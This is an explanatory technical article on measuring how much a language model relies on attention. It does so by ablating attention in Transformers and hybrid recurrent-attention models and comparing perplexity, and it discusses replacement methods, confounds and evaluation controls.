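# Measuring how much a language model depends on attention by removing it and recording the rise in perplexity

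## What the test measures

A language model predicts text, and most large ones use a mechanism called attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. A growing number combine attention with other mechanisms that do a similar job with less computation. A simple way to measure how much a model's predictions depend on attention is to switch it off and see how much worse they get. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts a given text.

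### Prediction, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its weights so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define the error that training reduces as the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. For a text of T tokens:

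loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, one with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp(loss)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. The same textbook's chapter on simpler models, *n gram language models*, illustrates this with a toy language of three colour words. If a model gives each colour a probability of one third, its perplexity is exactly 3. If it gives red a probability of 0.8 and the text is "red red red red blue", perplexity falls to 1.89, although the language still has three words. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so each extra nat of loss multiplies it by about 2.7, and a modest rise in loss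 can produce a very large perplexity.

The chapter also describes an experiment based on an idea similar to the attention test. It compares the perplexity of three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. The less of the preceding text a model can use, the worse it predicts. Removing attention from a large model takes away one of the ways earlier text can affect its predictions, and the rise in perplexity measures how much worse those predictions become.

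Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so figures from models with different vocabularies are hard to compare. The attention test largely avoids this problem because it compares a model with an altered copy of itself on the same tokens.

### Attention in a Transformer

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the standard design for language models. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is just the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. A layer makes two additions:

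h′ = h + attention(h)

h(next layer) = h′ + feedforward(h′)

(The equations leave out the rescaling that real models apply to the vector before each step.) The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately, so only attention, the layer's token mixer, moves information between tokens.

Attention does this in a few steps. From each token's vector the model computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. It then takes the current token's query and multiplies it with the key of every token up to that point, which gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

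outputᵢ = W × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, vⱼ is the value of token j, and W is a learned matrix that maps the result into the residual stream. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and adds their outputs.

Attention lets a model reach a token a thousand places back as easily as the previous one, provided that token's key matches the current query. But the model must keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache that grows with the text, and the total computation grows with the square of the text's length.

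Because the output of attention is added to a running sum, the rest of the model still runs when the term attention(h) is deleted. In a pure Transformer, deleting the term from every layer has a partly predictable result, because no token can then receive information from any other. Elhage and colleagues showed that the best a Transformer with no layers can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The same limit applies if the feed-forward parts are kept, since they also work on one token at a time. The result is much less predictable in a model that has a second way of carrying information from earlier tokens to later ones.

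### Recurrent layers and hybrid models

The alternative is to carry the past in a summary of fixed size. The model keeps a matrix, the state, which it updates at each token and then reads. Mamba-2, a widely used mechanism from the family of state-space models (SSMs), does this in a way that Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write in simplified form as:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ,  outputₜ = Sₜ qₜ

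The product vₜ kₜᵀ stores the value v under the key k, and multiplying the state by a query q that resembles k brings back something close to v. The factor αₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the text, fades everything already stored. That is a blunt way to forget, since one outdated item cannot go without weakening all the others. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed Gated DeltaNet, which first erases part of what the state holds under the current key and only then writes:

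Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and βₜ sets how strongly the new value replaces the old. Researchers class Gated DeltaNet as "linear attention". The name is unfortunate here, because the mechanism has no softmax and keeps no record of individual tokens. For the purposes of the test it belongs with Mamba-2 in the recurrent pathway, and "attention" means softmax attention only.

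*STEPQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing these states, notes that the state has the same number of elements however long the text becomes. This saves memory, but the state can hold only a limited number of items before they interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues measured the effect by placing a number in a long text and asking models with 1.3 billion parameters to retrieve it. Gated DeltaNet succeeded every time in texts of about 1,000 tokens but only 29.6% of the time at 8,000, while Mamba-2 fell from 99.4% to 17.0%. Softmax attention keeps its clearest advantage in retrieval, which means finding and repeating a specific item from earlier in the prompt. This advantage is a large part of why designers who want more efficient models still keep some attention.

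Models with both pathways are called hybrids. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025), a survey of alternatives to the Transformer, divides them by whether the two mechanisms sit in series or side by side. In a sequential hybrid each layer has a single token mixer:

h′ = h + mixer(h), where the mixer is attention in some layers and recurrent in the others

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small example from Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its 24 layers come in six groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, and every mixer has a feed-forward part after it. In a parallel hybrid, both mechanisms work on the same input in every layer and the layer adds both results:

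h′ = h + attention(h) + SSM(h)

The feed-forward part then follows as before. *Falcon-H1* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes this design. Attention has a small share of each layer's internal channels, which are split among the SSM, attention and feed-forward parts in a ratio of roughly 2:1:5.

A model's layout affects whether its layers can still mix tokens once attention is removed. Every layer of Falcon-H1 still has a working token mixer, while six layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B are left without one.

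### Ablation and functional dependence

Ablation means removing or replacing the output of a component in a trained model, without retraining, to see what changes. The term comes from surgery, and the logic is the same as in studies of brain lesions. Ablation measures functional dependence, which is how much a trained model's performance falls when a component is missing and the rest of the model does not adjust.

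The test measures a trained model's perplexity on ordinary text, then measures it again on the same text with some or all of the model's attention switched off. The rise in perplexity serves as a sign of how far the model depends on the attention that was removed.

The test takes little compute. It needs no training run, and no one has to collect labels because the correct prediction at each point is the next token in the text. The model predicts each token from the true text before it, so a single forward pass (one run of the model over a passage) scores every token in the passage. A basic version needs one pass per passage with attention on and one with it off. To turn attention off, an experimenter usually attaches a hook, a few lines of code that intercept a component's output while the model runs, and detaches it afterwards, leaving the weights unchanged. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó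 (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, chose models of under a billion parameters so that they could run more than eighty different removals per model on a single graphics processor.

Researchers have long used ablation to diagnose neural networks, and Borobia and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Meyes and colleagues. Engineers who prune Transformers have for years removed individual attention heads or whole layers to see which ones a model can do without. Hybrid models made it possible to compare two kinds of token mixer within one model. *Hymba* (2024), which presented an early parallel hybrid, gauged the importance of the attention and SSM heads in each layer by changing the factors that scale their outputs. In 2026 Borobia and colleagues systematically removed whole pathways from Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B, using perplexity as one of their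 measures.

### Why anyone wants to know

Designers of hybrid models have to decide how much attention to include. Every attention layer adds to a cache that grows with the text, so a model that barely uses its attention wastes memory, while one that depends on it heavily may need more of it. People who compress models after training face a similar choice about which parts they can prune or store at lower precision and which they should leave alone. They can't learn this from an average score on question-answering benchmarks, because it does not separate one component's contribution from another's.

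The test is also useful for speeding models up. In speculative decoding, a fast drafter proposes several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. Some methods use the model itself as the drafter by skipping layers, with reported speedups of 1.3 to 2.2 times on ordinary Transformers. A hybrid can instead draft with its attention switched off. In *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) call the perplexity ratio (perplexity after removal divided by perplexity before) a "cheap diagnostic" for whether that will work.

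The remaining reason for the test concerns researchers who study how models work internally. Much of their work looks at attention, partly because the weights Aᵢⱼ give a readable table of which token drew on which. Most research on how attention heads work together has studied Transformers. In a hybrid, such a table covers only part of the information passing between tokens. The documentation for the *qwen3_5 module* in TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, therefore treats attention as optional in each layer. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers have no attention weights to display. If the model predicts text nearly as well with attention off, an inspection confined to attention is probably missing most of the computation behind ordinary prediction. A large rise in perplexity gives more reason to study attention, but it does not show that the other 18 layers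 can safely be ignored.

### Three separate questions

It is easy to slide from the result of this test to claims that it does not support. Three questions need to stay apart.

The test addresses whether a trained model needs attention. The result holds only for that model, the kind of text used and the way attention was switched off.

Ablation cannot show whether a model trained without attention would do as well. The other parts of the model adapted to attention during training, and a model that never had it would have learned to manage differently. Borobia and colleagues also note that removing a component after training is not equivalent to training without it. A model could well collapse when its attention is removed even if another model, trained without attention, predicts text almost as well. Testing this requires training new models. The developers of Falcon-H1 trained 21 variants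 of about 1.2 billion parameters, dividing the same budget of channels differently among SSM, attention and feed-forward parts, and found that giving attention a larger share made the loss clearly worse. The smallest share they tried was one eighth, however, so the experiment favours a little attention over a lot but doesn't show what happens with none. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) comes closer to testing this by comparing non-hybrid models with hybrids of Mamba and sliding-window attention, in which a token can look back only over a limited stretch of text. The hybrids consistently did better.

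A rise in perplexity after attention is removed shows that attention was useful to the model, but not what it was doing. Elhage and colleagues studied what attention does by taking apart small Transformers that had only attention layers and tracing how particular heads affected the output. They found induction heads, which explain how these small models learn from earlier parts of a prompt and which develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Switching off all the attention in one of those models would also have raised its perplexity, but the increase alone would not have revealed the induction heads.

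## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

An experimenter who removes attention must choose how much to remove, from a single head to the whole attention pathway, and what the rest of the model receives in place of the removed output. Different choices can give very different rises in perplexity on the same model and text.

### From one head to the whole pathway

The smallest unit commonly removed is a single attention head. Testing every head separately takes L × H evaluations for a model with L layers and H heads in each, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes. The smaller version of BERT, an early Transformer that reads a text in both directions, has 144 heads. Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that most of them contributed little to its performance. BERT may still depend heavily on attention, because two heads may supply the same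 information, so that the model can lose either one without harm but not both. Adding up the effects of removing each head separately therefore does not give the effect of removing them all.

Removing larger units, such as layers, helps to show where the model depends on attention. Borobia and colleagues removed attention from one layer at a time, and in Falcon-H1-0.5B they also removed it from the early, middle or late third of the model's 36 layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead ranks the heads by what they do and removes growing fractions of them, from 1% to 20%. Measuring how much the model depends on attention overall requires removing the whole attention pathway.

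Removal is only one way to test whether a model needs a unit, and a layer that looks redundant on one test may not look redundant on another. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared tests of whether whole Transformer layers are redundant, including overwriting one layer's weights with another's and swapping two layers. On Qwen3-8B, pruning guided by the swapping test did several times less damage than pruning guided by the overwriting test, for the same number of layers removed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two did equally well.

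### Why skipping a layer removes too much

An attention layer in a sequential hybrid adds attention(h) to the residual stream to give h′, and then adds feedforward(h′). Setting only the attention term to zero leaves the feed-forward part running on the unchanged vector:

h(next layer) = h + feedforward(h)

A layer skip passes the input straight through:

h(next layer) = h

Skipping a layer therefore removes both attention(h) and feedforward(h′). Borobia and colleagues skipped the six attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which also removed six of its 24 feed-forward parts. The resulting rise in perplexity combines the effects of both removals. No later calculation can separate them, because each feed-forward part's contribution depends on what attention adds first.

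In a parallel hybrid the same problem does not arise. Setting the attention branch to zero gives:

h′ = h + SSM(h)

The feed-forward part still runs on h′, but h′ now has a different value. Borobia and colleagues did this to Falcon-H1-0.5B. They warn against comparing effect sizes between the two models as if the interventions were identical, and they base their main conclusions on comparisons within each model.

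The confound is easy to avoid by attaching the hook to the attention module instead of the whole layer, which removes only attention in a sequential hybrid too. A layer skip is still the right choice for someone who plans to delete whole layers, since it reproduces what the pruned model would do.

To remove a single head, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* replaces that head's slice of the layer's joined head outputs just before the layer multiplies them by the matrix W, because the multiplication mixes the heads together. Some models add a fixed bias after the multiplication. Zeroing the heads leaves this bias in place, while zeroing the module's final output removes it.

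### The possible replacements

Write a(x) for the output of the chosen attention unit on a text x. The main replacements are:

| Replacement | What the model receives instead of a(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the model predict when the unit adds nothing? |
| Mean | the average of a(x′) over many texts x′ | How much does it matter that the output varies with the text? |
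| Resampled | a(x′) for one other text x′, picked at random | What happens when the output is realistic but belongs to another text? |
| Optimal constant | the fixed a* that gives the lowest loss | How well could the model do with no information from the unit? |
| Fixed attention matrix | W × Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ vⱼ, where C is the average of A over many texts | How much does it matter that the attention weights adapt to the text? |
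| Zero queries and keys | W × (1/i) × Σⱼ vⱼ, summed over tokens 1 to i | How much does it matter that attention favours some tokens over others? |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement does not depend on the current text. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal-constant ablation are all total. Fixing the attention matrix or setting the queries and keys to zero is not total, because the values vⱼ still come from the current text and pass from token to token.

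### A constant of 10 and a signal of 1

Zero and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose an attention unit always outputs 10 plus a signal of +1 or −1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes the general case as a mean μ plus a variation δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x).

Let the next token always be A or B, equally often, and let the model's preference for A over B be:

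preference = (a(x) − 10) + r(x)

The preference is the difference between the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The term r(x) comes from the rest of the model and is +5 when A is correct and −5 when B is correct. The attention signal has the same sign and adds +1 or −1. The rest of the model learned to subtract 10 during training because the constant was always there.

Without ablation, the correct token leads by 6 and the loss is about 0.002 nats. Under mean ablation it leads by 5, the loss is about 0.007, and perplexity rises by 0.4%. Under zero ablation the preference becomes r(x) − 10, which is −5 when A is correct and −15 when B is correct, so the model always predicts B. Its loss is about 5 nats on half the tokens and almost zero on the other half, so the average is about 2.5 and perplexity is about twelve times as high as without ablation.

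Both results are correct, because the model cannot run properly without the constant but hardly depends on the signal. Attention exists to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the constant carries none because it is the same for every text. Mean ablation therefore correctly measures how much the model depends on information that arrives through attention in this case, while zero ablation greatly overstates it.

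The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has made the same argument about a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) applies it to a small model trained to continue number sequences. Replacing the first layer's heads with their averages over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggested that the heads' output depends little on the input.

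### Wrong information and missing information

Resampling looks like the most natural replacement, because the model receives a value that it really does produce on some text. Its weakness shows up if the example changes so that the signal does all the work:

preference = 5 × (a(x) − 10)

Mean ablation now gives a preference of zero, so the model assigns each token a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. A resampled value has the wrong sign half the time, which makes the model confidently wrong, so the average loss is 2.5 nats. Both methods remove the same information, but resampling also puts false information in its place.

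Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat one text as if it were another. It can also give later layers a combination of values that no training text ever produced, for example when one component's output fits a question about geography and the others fit a recipe. Li and Janson want a measure of deletion with as little spoofing as possible, and they get it by searching for the constant that does least harm:

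a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when a replaces a(x)

No total ablation can give a lower average loss than this one. Resampling, for instance, amounts to trying many constants and averaging the losses, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. Any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation is therefore due to spoofing.

There is no formula for a*, so an experimenter has to find it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and trains for up to 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 20. It checks the loss on held-out examples every 50 steps and stops after 150 steps without improvement. The model's weights stay fixed.

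The mean would be the best constant if the later layers responded linearly to a(x) and the error were squared distance. Real models are far from linear, so the best constant can differ greatly from the mean.

Li and Janson measured loss against the intact model's own predictions, while a perplexity test measures it against the actual next tokens. A constant fitted to actual tokens can reflect features of the text, such as the vocabulary of medical articles, and lower the loss for reasons unrelated to attention. The fitting text should therefore be separate from the test text.

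### Fixed attention matrices

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, wanted to know how far models rely on attention weights that adapt to the text. Their method, PAPA, runs a model on a collection of unlabelled texts and averages each head's attention matrix entry by entry:

C = (1/N) × Σ A(text n), over N texts

The head then uses C for every text. This doesn't affect a head that always reads the previous token, but a head that searches for a particular name can no longer do so.

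The PAPA study tested its method on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three models that read text in both directions. Holding every attention matrix constant cut scores on six language tasks by 8% on average, and holding half of them constant made little or no difference. The study concluded that attention matters less than most people think.

That conclusion needs some care, because information still moves between tokens in the altered models, along fixed routes. Hassid and colleagues call these models "attention-free", but point out that each word's representation still depends on all the other words. They also trained a small classifier on top of each altered model, which gave it some chance to adapt. When they tested the models on predicting masked words instead, the logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity roughly tripled or quadrupled. They attribute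 this larger drop in performance to the models being specialised in their pretraining task. They support this explanation with ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44.

In RoBERTa, replacing attention with its averaged pattern, as PAPA does, reduced scores less than setting it to zero. On recognising names of people and places, the intact model scored 0.92, the model with PAPA 0.89 and the model with zeroed attention 0.57. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the scores were 0.47, 0.31 and 0.09. For name recognition, nearly all the damage from zeroing attention came from losing the averaged pattern rather than from losing attention's adaptation to the text.

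### Zero queries and keys

Another way to disable a head is to set the weights that produce its queries and keys to zero. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) calls this "zero-ablation" and uses it in the Pythia models to study heads that help determine the meaning of an ambiguous word.

This does not turn attention off. As Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, explain, queries and keys determine where attention takes information from, and values determine what it takes. The weight from token i to token j is:

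Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), summed over tokens 1 to i

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. If queries and keys are zero, every exponential equals 1 and every weight equals 1/i. The head now gives each token a plain average of the values of all the tokens up to that point. Such an average loses word order and most detail, but it can still convey the topic of a text.

One of the test sentences in *Start Making Sense(s)* is "She liked the marinated lamb", where "marinated" shows that the lamb is meat. In the smallest Pythia model, one head gave the clarifying word an average weight of 0.76. Setting the queries and keys to zero makes a head attend equally to all the tokens available to it, so "lamb" would still give "marinated" a weight of 0.2 if each word were one token. This intervention suits a study of where heads attend, but it understates how much a model depends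 on having attention at all.

*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) uses the clearer name "uniform ablation" for forcing equal weights. The weights are exactly equal only if the model adds no bias to its queries and keys. With a bias, some position encodings can still make the weights vary with distance.

### Blocking only what came earlier

The methods described so far act on every token. Others leave both pathways working and block only the information that passes from an earlier segment of the text to a later one, such as from a document to a question about it.

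Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, do this to attention with a mask, which they add to the score between token t and an earlier token s before the softmax:

M(t, s) = 0 if s ≤ t and both tokens are in the same segment; −∞ otherwise

A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so tokens in the later segment can attend only to one another. To block the recurrent pathway instead, Lee and colleagues clear the state at the boundary. For Gated DeltaNet this amounts to adding a switch cₜ to the usual update:

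Sₜ = cₜ αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

The switch is 0 at the first token of a new segment and 1 everywhere else.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) get a similar effect by editing the model's memory. They run the model on the context, save the key-value cache and the recurrent state, then discard one of the two before continuing with the question.

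Dropping the cache means deleting its entries, not filling them with zeros. A zero key gets a score of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so it still takes a share of the attention weight.

Dropping a memory store is also easy to get wrong without noticing. Many public implementations use a saved recurrent state only when the next input is a single token. If the question is fed in as one block, the code starts from an empty state without warning, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the recurrent pathway carries no information. Afendulev and colleagues therefore compare the model's output scores with the saved state and with an empty one. In one model the largest difference was 0.0000, which showed that the saved state was not being used. When they fed in the question one token at a time, the largest difference was 12.1.

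These methods can show what each pathway carries forward, including which one a model uses to recall exact items. They measure only part of the model's dependence on attention, because attention still works inside each segment and helped build the recurrent state that crosses the boundary. To use them with perplexity, an experimenter would split ordinary passages in two and score only the second part.

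### How much the replacement changes the result

Li and Janson compared ablation types on GPT-2 small by removing each of its 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers in turn. Their prompts required the model to work out which of two people received something. Replacing a component's output with zeros raised loss by 0.0584 on average, compared with 0.0559 for resampling, 0.0405 for the mean and 0.0035 for the optimal constant. For the median component, the optimal constant raised loss 11% as much as zeros and 33% as much as the mean.

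The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a more careful replacement, which takes the component's output from a nearly identical prompt with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.59 for zeros, 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.91 for the optimal constant.

In other experiments, zeros and the mean gave much closer results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 points when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3 when the mean did, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. On simpler arithmetic, the score fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points.

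*Successor Heads* (2023) compares mean ablation with resampling ablation on heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "one" into "two". This behaviour was credited with 6.5% of the heads' indirect effects, which pass through later parts of the model, under mean ablation and 5.8% under resampling.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) looks at a different side effect. Zeroing one head changes the input to later layers, which can change where their heads attend. A second version of the experiment recorded all the attention weights in a normal run and held them fixed during the ablation, with similar results.

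The example with the constant of 10 suggests why these findings differ. Heads chosen for their strong effect on one task have a large signal, so the treatment of the constant matters less. A typical component has a weak signal, so the constant can dominate the result. Removing all attention at once removes weak and strong heads alike, so the choice of replacement is likely to matter. None of these experiments tested that case directly, and the GPT-2 figures come from a narrow set of prompts, so they are a poor guide to the size of the difference on ordinary text.

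### Why zeros can disrupt later layers

Every part of a model reads the residual stream, and training fits each part to the range of values that normally appears there. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more aggressive method because zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter. In its experiments, which cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain performance.

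The rescaling step before each part of a layer adds to the problem. Suppose the residual stream holds 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the model rescales the vector to length 1. The smaller entry becomes about 0.1. If an ablation removes the 10, the same entry becomes 1 after rescaling, ten times larger than anything the next part received in training, even though its value before rescaling is unchanged.

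Attention can produce constants of this kind through attention sinks. The weights in a head must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and the weight then often goes to the first token, which in many models is a marker that opens every text. The head's output is then close to that marker's value vector, which is the same each time. Hassid and colleagues saw a related pattern in RoBERTa, where in about 40% of heads most of the average weight went to the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input.

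Attention sinks tend to occur with massive activations, a few numbers in a token's residual vector that are far larger than the rest and vary little from text to text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), setting these numbers to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to infinity in one model and to 5,729 in another. Setting them to their averages gave perplexities of 5.47 and 4.88, almost the same as without any intervention. The models therefore relied on the presence of these numbers but not on their variation, as with the constant of 10.

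*House of Cards* (2024) traces massive activations to the feed-forward part of an early layer. Skipping that layer could therefore remove them and cause a collapse that has little to do with attention. The same paper finds that massive activations always appear when the opening marker comes first. Without the marker, Mistral-7B develops them at the first full stop or similar token instead. Leaving out the marker may therefore move the sink into the middle of the text. These results come from Transformers, and hybrids may differ.

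Sinks matter most when some attention remains. If an experiment removes attention from a few layers, the heads in other layers still use the sink and may work poorly if it changes. A segment mask has a similar side effect because it hides the whole earlier segment, including the first token. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that discarding one memory store creates a combination that does not occur in normal use. As a check, they paired the cache from one real context with the recurrent state from another, so that neither was empty, and found the same division of labour.

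Li and Janson point out that almost any change inside a model produces a combination of values that never occurred in training. A replacement should be judged by whether it gives later layers false information. Zeros would reasonably indicate absence in a model trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training. In other models, zero has no such meaning and may be a very unusual value.

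### A recommended default

Mean ablation of the whole attention pathway is the best default for a general test of dependence on attention. The hook should be on the attention module so that every feed-forward part keeps running. The means should come from the intact model on ordinary text that is separate from the test text. One average vector per attention layer is enough, and storing and adding it takes almost no memory or compute.

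The first token should keep its normal attention output. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so keeping this output lets through no information from other tokens, and it avoids disturbing an attention sink. Li and Janson leave the first position alone for similar reasons when they use zeros or optimal constants. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) likewise keeps separate averages for starting tokens and all others. Leaving the first ten or so positions out of the average is also sensible, because early positions can be atypical.

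Mean ablation stops attention from passing any information between tokens, whereas fixing the attention matrix or setting queries and keys to zero still lets some through. It also keeps the constants that later layers rely on, and it needs no fitting. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* uses a similar method, replacing heads with their averages on natural text and measuring the rise in loss on 10,000 documents.

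*Thinking Sparks!* reports that the practical versions of mean ablation often failed to separate important groups of heads from unimportant ones, so it uses zeros instead. Zeros are a reasonable choice for ranking heads, and the paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. But exaggerating differences is a drawback when measuring how much a model depends on attention. If two groups of heads mostly add constants, a small difference between their effects may be the correct result.

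Zero ablation is also worth running, since it takes only one more pass over the text. If the two results are close, the choice of replacement hardly matters. If zero ablation raises perplexity far more, much of that rise probably comes from removing the constant part of the attention output. If mean ablation itself causes a large rise, replacing the means with constants fitted to minimize perplexity will show how much of the rise remains.

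## Calculating the rise in perplexity and setting up controls

Once an experimenter has chosen what to remove and what to replace it with, they can measure the rise in perplexity with a few lines of code. Most mistakes come from small differences between the two runs or from treating the final ratio as more precise than it is.

### Running the test

Both runs must use the same text, split in the same way. A model reads a limited number of tokens at once, so the experimenter splits long documents into windows. The context length is the size of a window, and the stride is the distance between the starts of consecutive windows. When the stride is shorter than the window, neighbouring windows overlap, and the repeated tokens serve only as context for the new ones.

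```
windows = split(documents, context = 2048, stride = 1024)

score(model):
    for each window:
        clear the attention cache and the recurrent state
        run the model on the window
        store -log p(correct token) for each token not yet scored
    return the stored losses, labelled by document

before = score(model)
hook   = attach to attention modules: output -> stored mean
during = score(model)
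remove hook
after  = score(model)
check that after equals before, within rounding

rise  = mean(during) - mean(before)
ratio = exp(rise)
```

The stride alone can change the result. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* tests GPT-2 large on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. With windows of 1,024 tokens and no overlap, perplexity is 19.44. With a stride of 512 it is 16.44, because tokens near the start of a window now have earlier text as context. Switching from a stride of 512 to no overlap between the two runs would therefore raise perplexity by 18% without removing anything from the model. A stride of half the window is a reasonable compromise between context and computing time, and Garcia used it to evaluate models with layers removed.

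The first token of a text has nothing before it, so a window of 2,048 tokens gives only 2,047 predictions. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) scored 49 separate windows of that size from *War and Peace*, for a total of 100,303 predictions in every condition. The study concerned recurrent layers that adjust some of their own weights as they process text, and Hu reset those weights between windows. A hybrid model's recurrent state also needs to be reset, because if it carries over between windows while the attention cache does not, the recurrent pathway can draw on more text than attention can.

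*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of perplexity on 546 kinds of text, scores each document separately instead of packing several into one window. This makes sense for the attention test too, since packing lets the model attend to unrelated text. In the same paper, one model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one collection and 14 on overlapping material from another. Collections can differ in how their makers processed the text, so the subject matter alone doesn't identify a test set.

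The last run confirms that removing the hook restored the model. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing a model's input, found its perplexity scores reproducible to 0.0001, with rounding in a 16-bit number format contributing about 0.00001. That 0.0001 is a useful tolerance, and a larger discrepancy suggests that the hook's changes were not fully removed. Comparing the module's output with the stored mean while the hook is attached shows whether the hook is working. This check is useful because a hook on the wrong module can give a ratio of exactly 1, the same result as a model that does not need attention.

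### From perplexity to nats

Let L₀ be the loss before ablation and L₁ the loss during it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so:

perplexity ratio = exp(L₁) / exp(L₀) = exp(L₁ − L₀)

The ratio and the rise in nats therefore contain the same information. In one of Hu's models, removing part of the layers' update raised loss by 0.029 nats and perplexity from 12.77 to 13.15, a ratio of 1.03. Freezing the updates altogether raised loss by 1.44 nats and perplexity to 54.18, a ratio of 4.24. For small effects, the rise in nats nearly equals the percentage rise in perplexity.

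Rises in loss, measured in nats, are easier to compare than rises in perplexity because they depend only on the ratio of the perplexities before and after removal. Rises in perplexity from 5 to 10 and from 50 to 100 are both rises of 0.69 nats, and both halve the typical probability of the correct token, although the second looks much larger. Rises in loss can also be added and subtracted. Suppose removing the early attention layers raises the loss by 0.3 nats, removing the late ones raises it by 0.2, and removing both raises it by 1.1. The joint removal then raises the loss by 0.6 nats more than the two separate removals combined, which is harder to see from the corresponding perplexity ratios of 1.35, 1.22 and 3.00.

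### One ratio, two kinds of damage

Perplexity is also the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of the correct tokens, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes. This form is convenient for working through a very short text by hand. Suppose a model gives four correct tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25:

perplexity = (2 × 2 × 4 × 4)^(1/4) = 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.83

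Now suppose that ablation leaves the first three unchanged but cuts the last to 0.001:

perplexity = (2 × 2 × 4 × 1,000)^(1/4) = 16,000^(1/4) ≈ 11.2

The ratio is close to 4. Dividing every probability by about 4 gives the same ratio.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.83 |
| One token fails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 11.2 |
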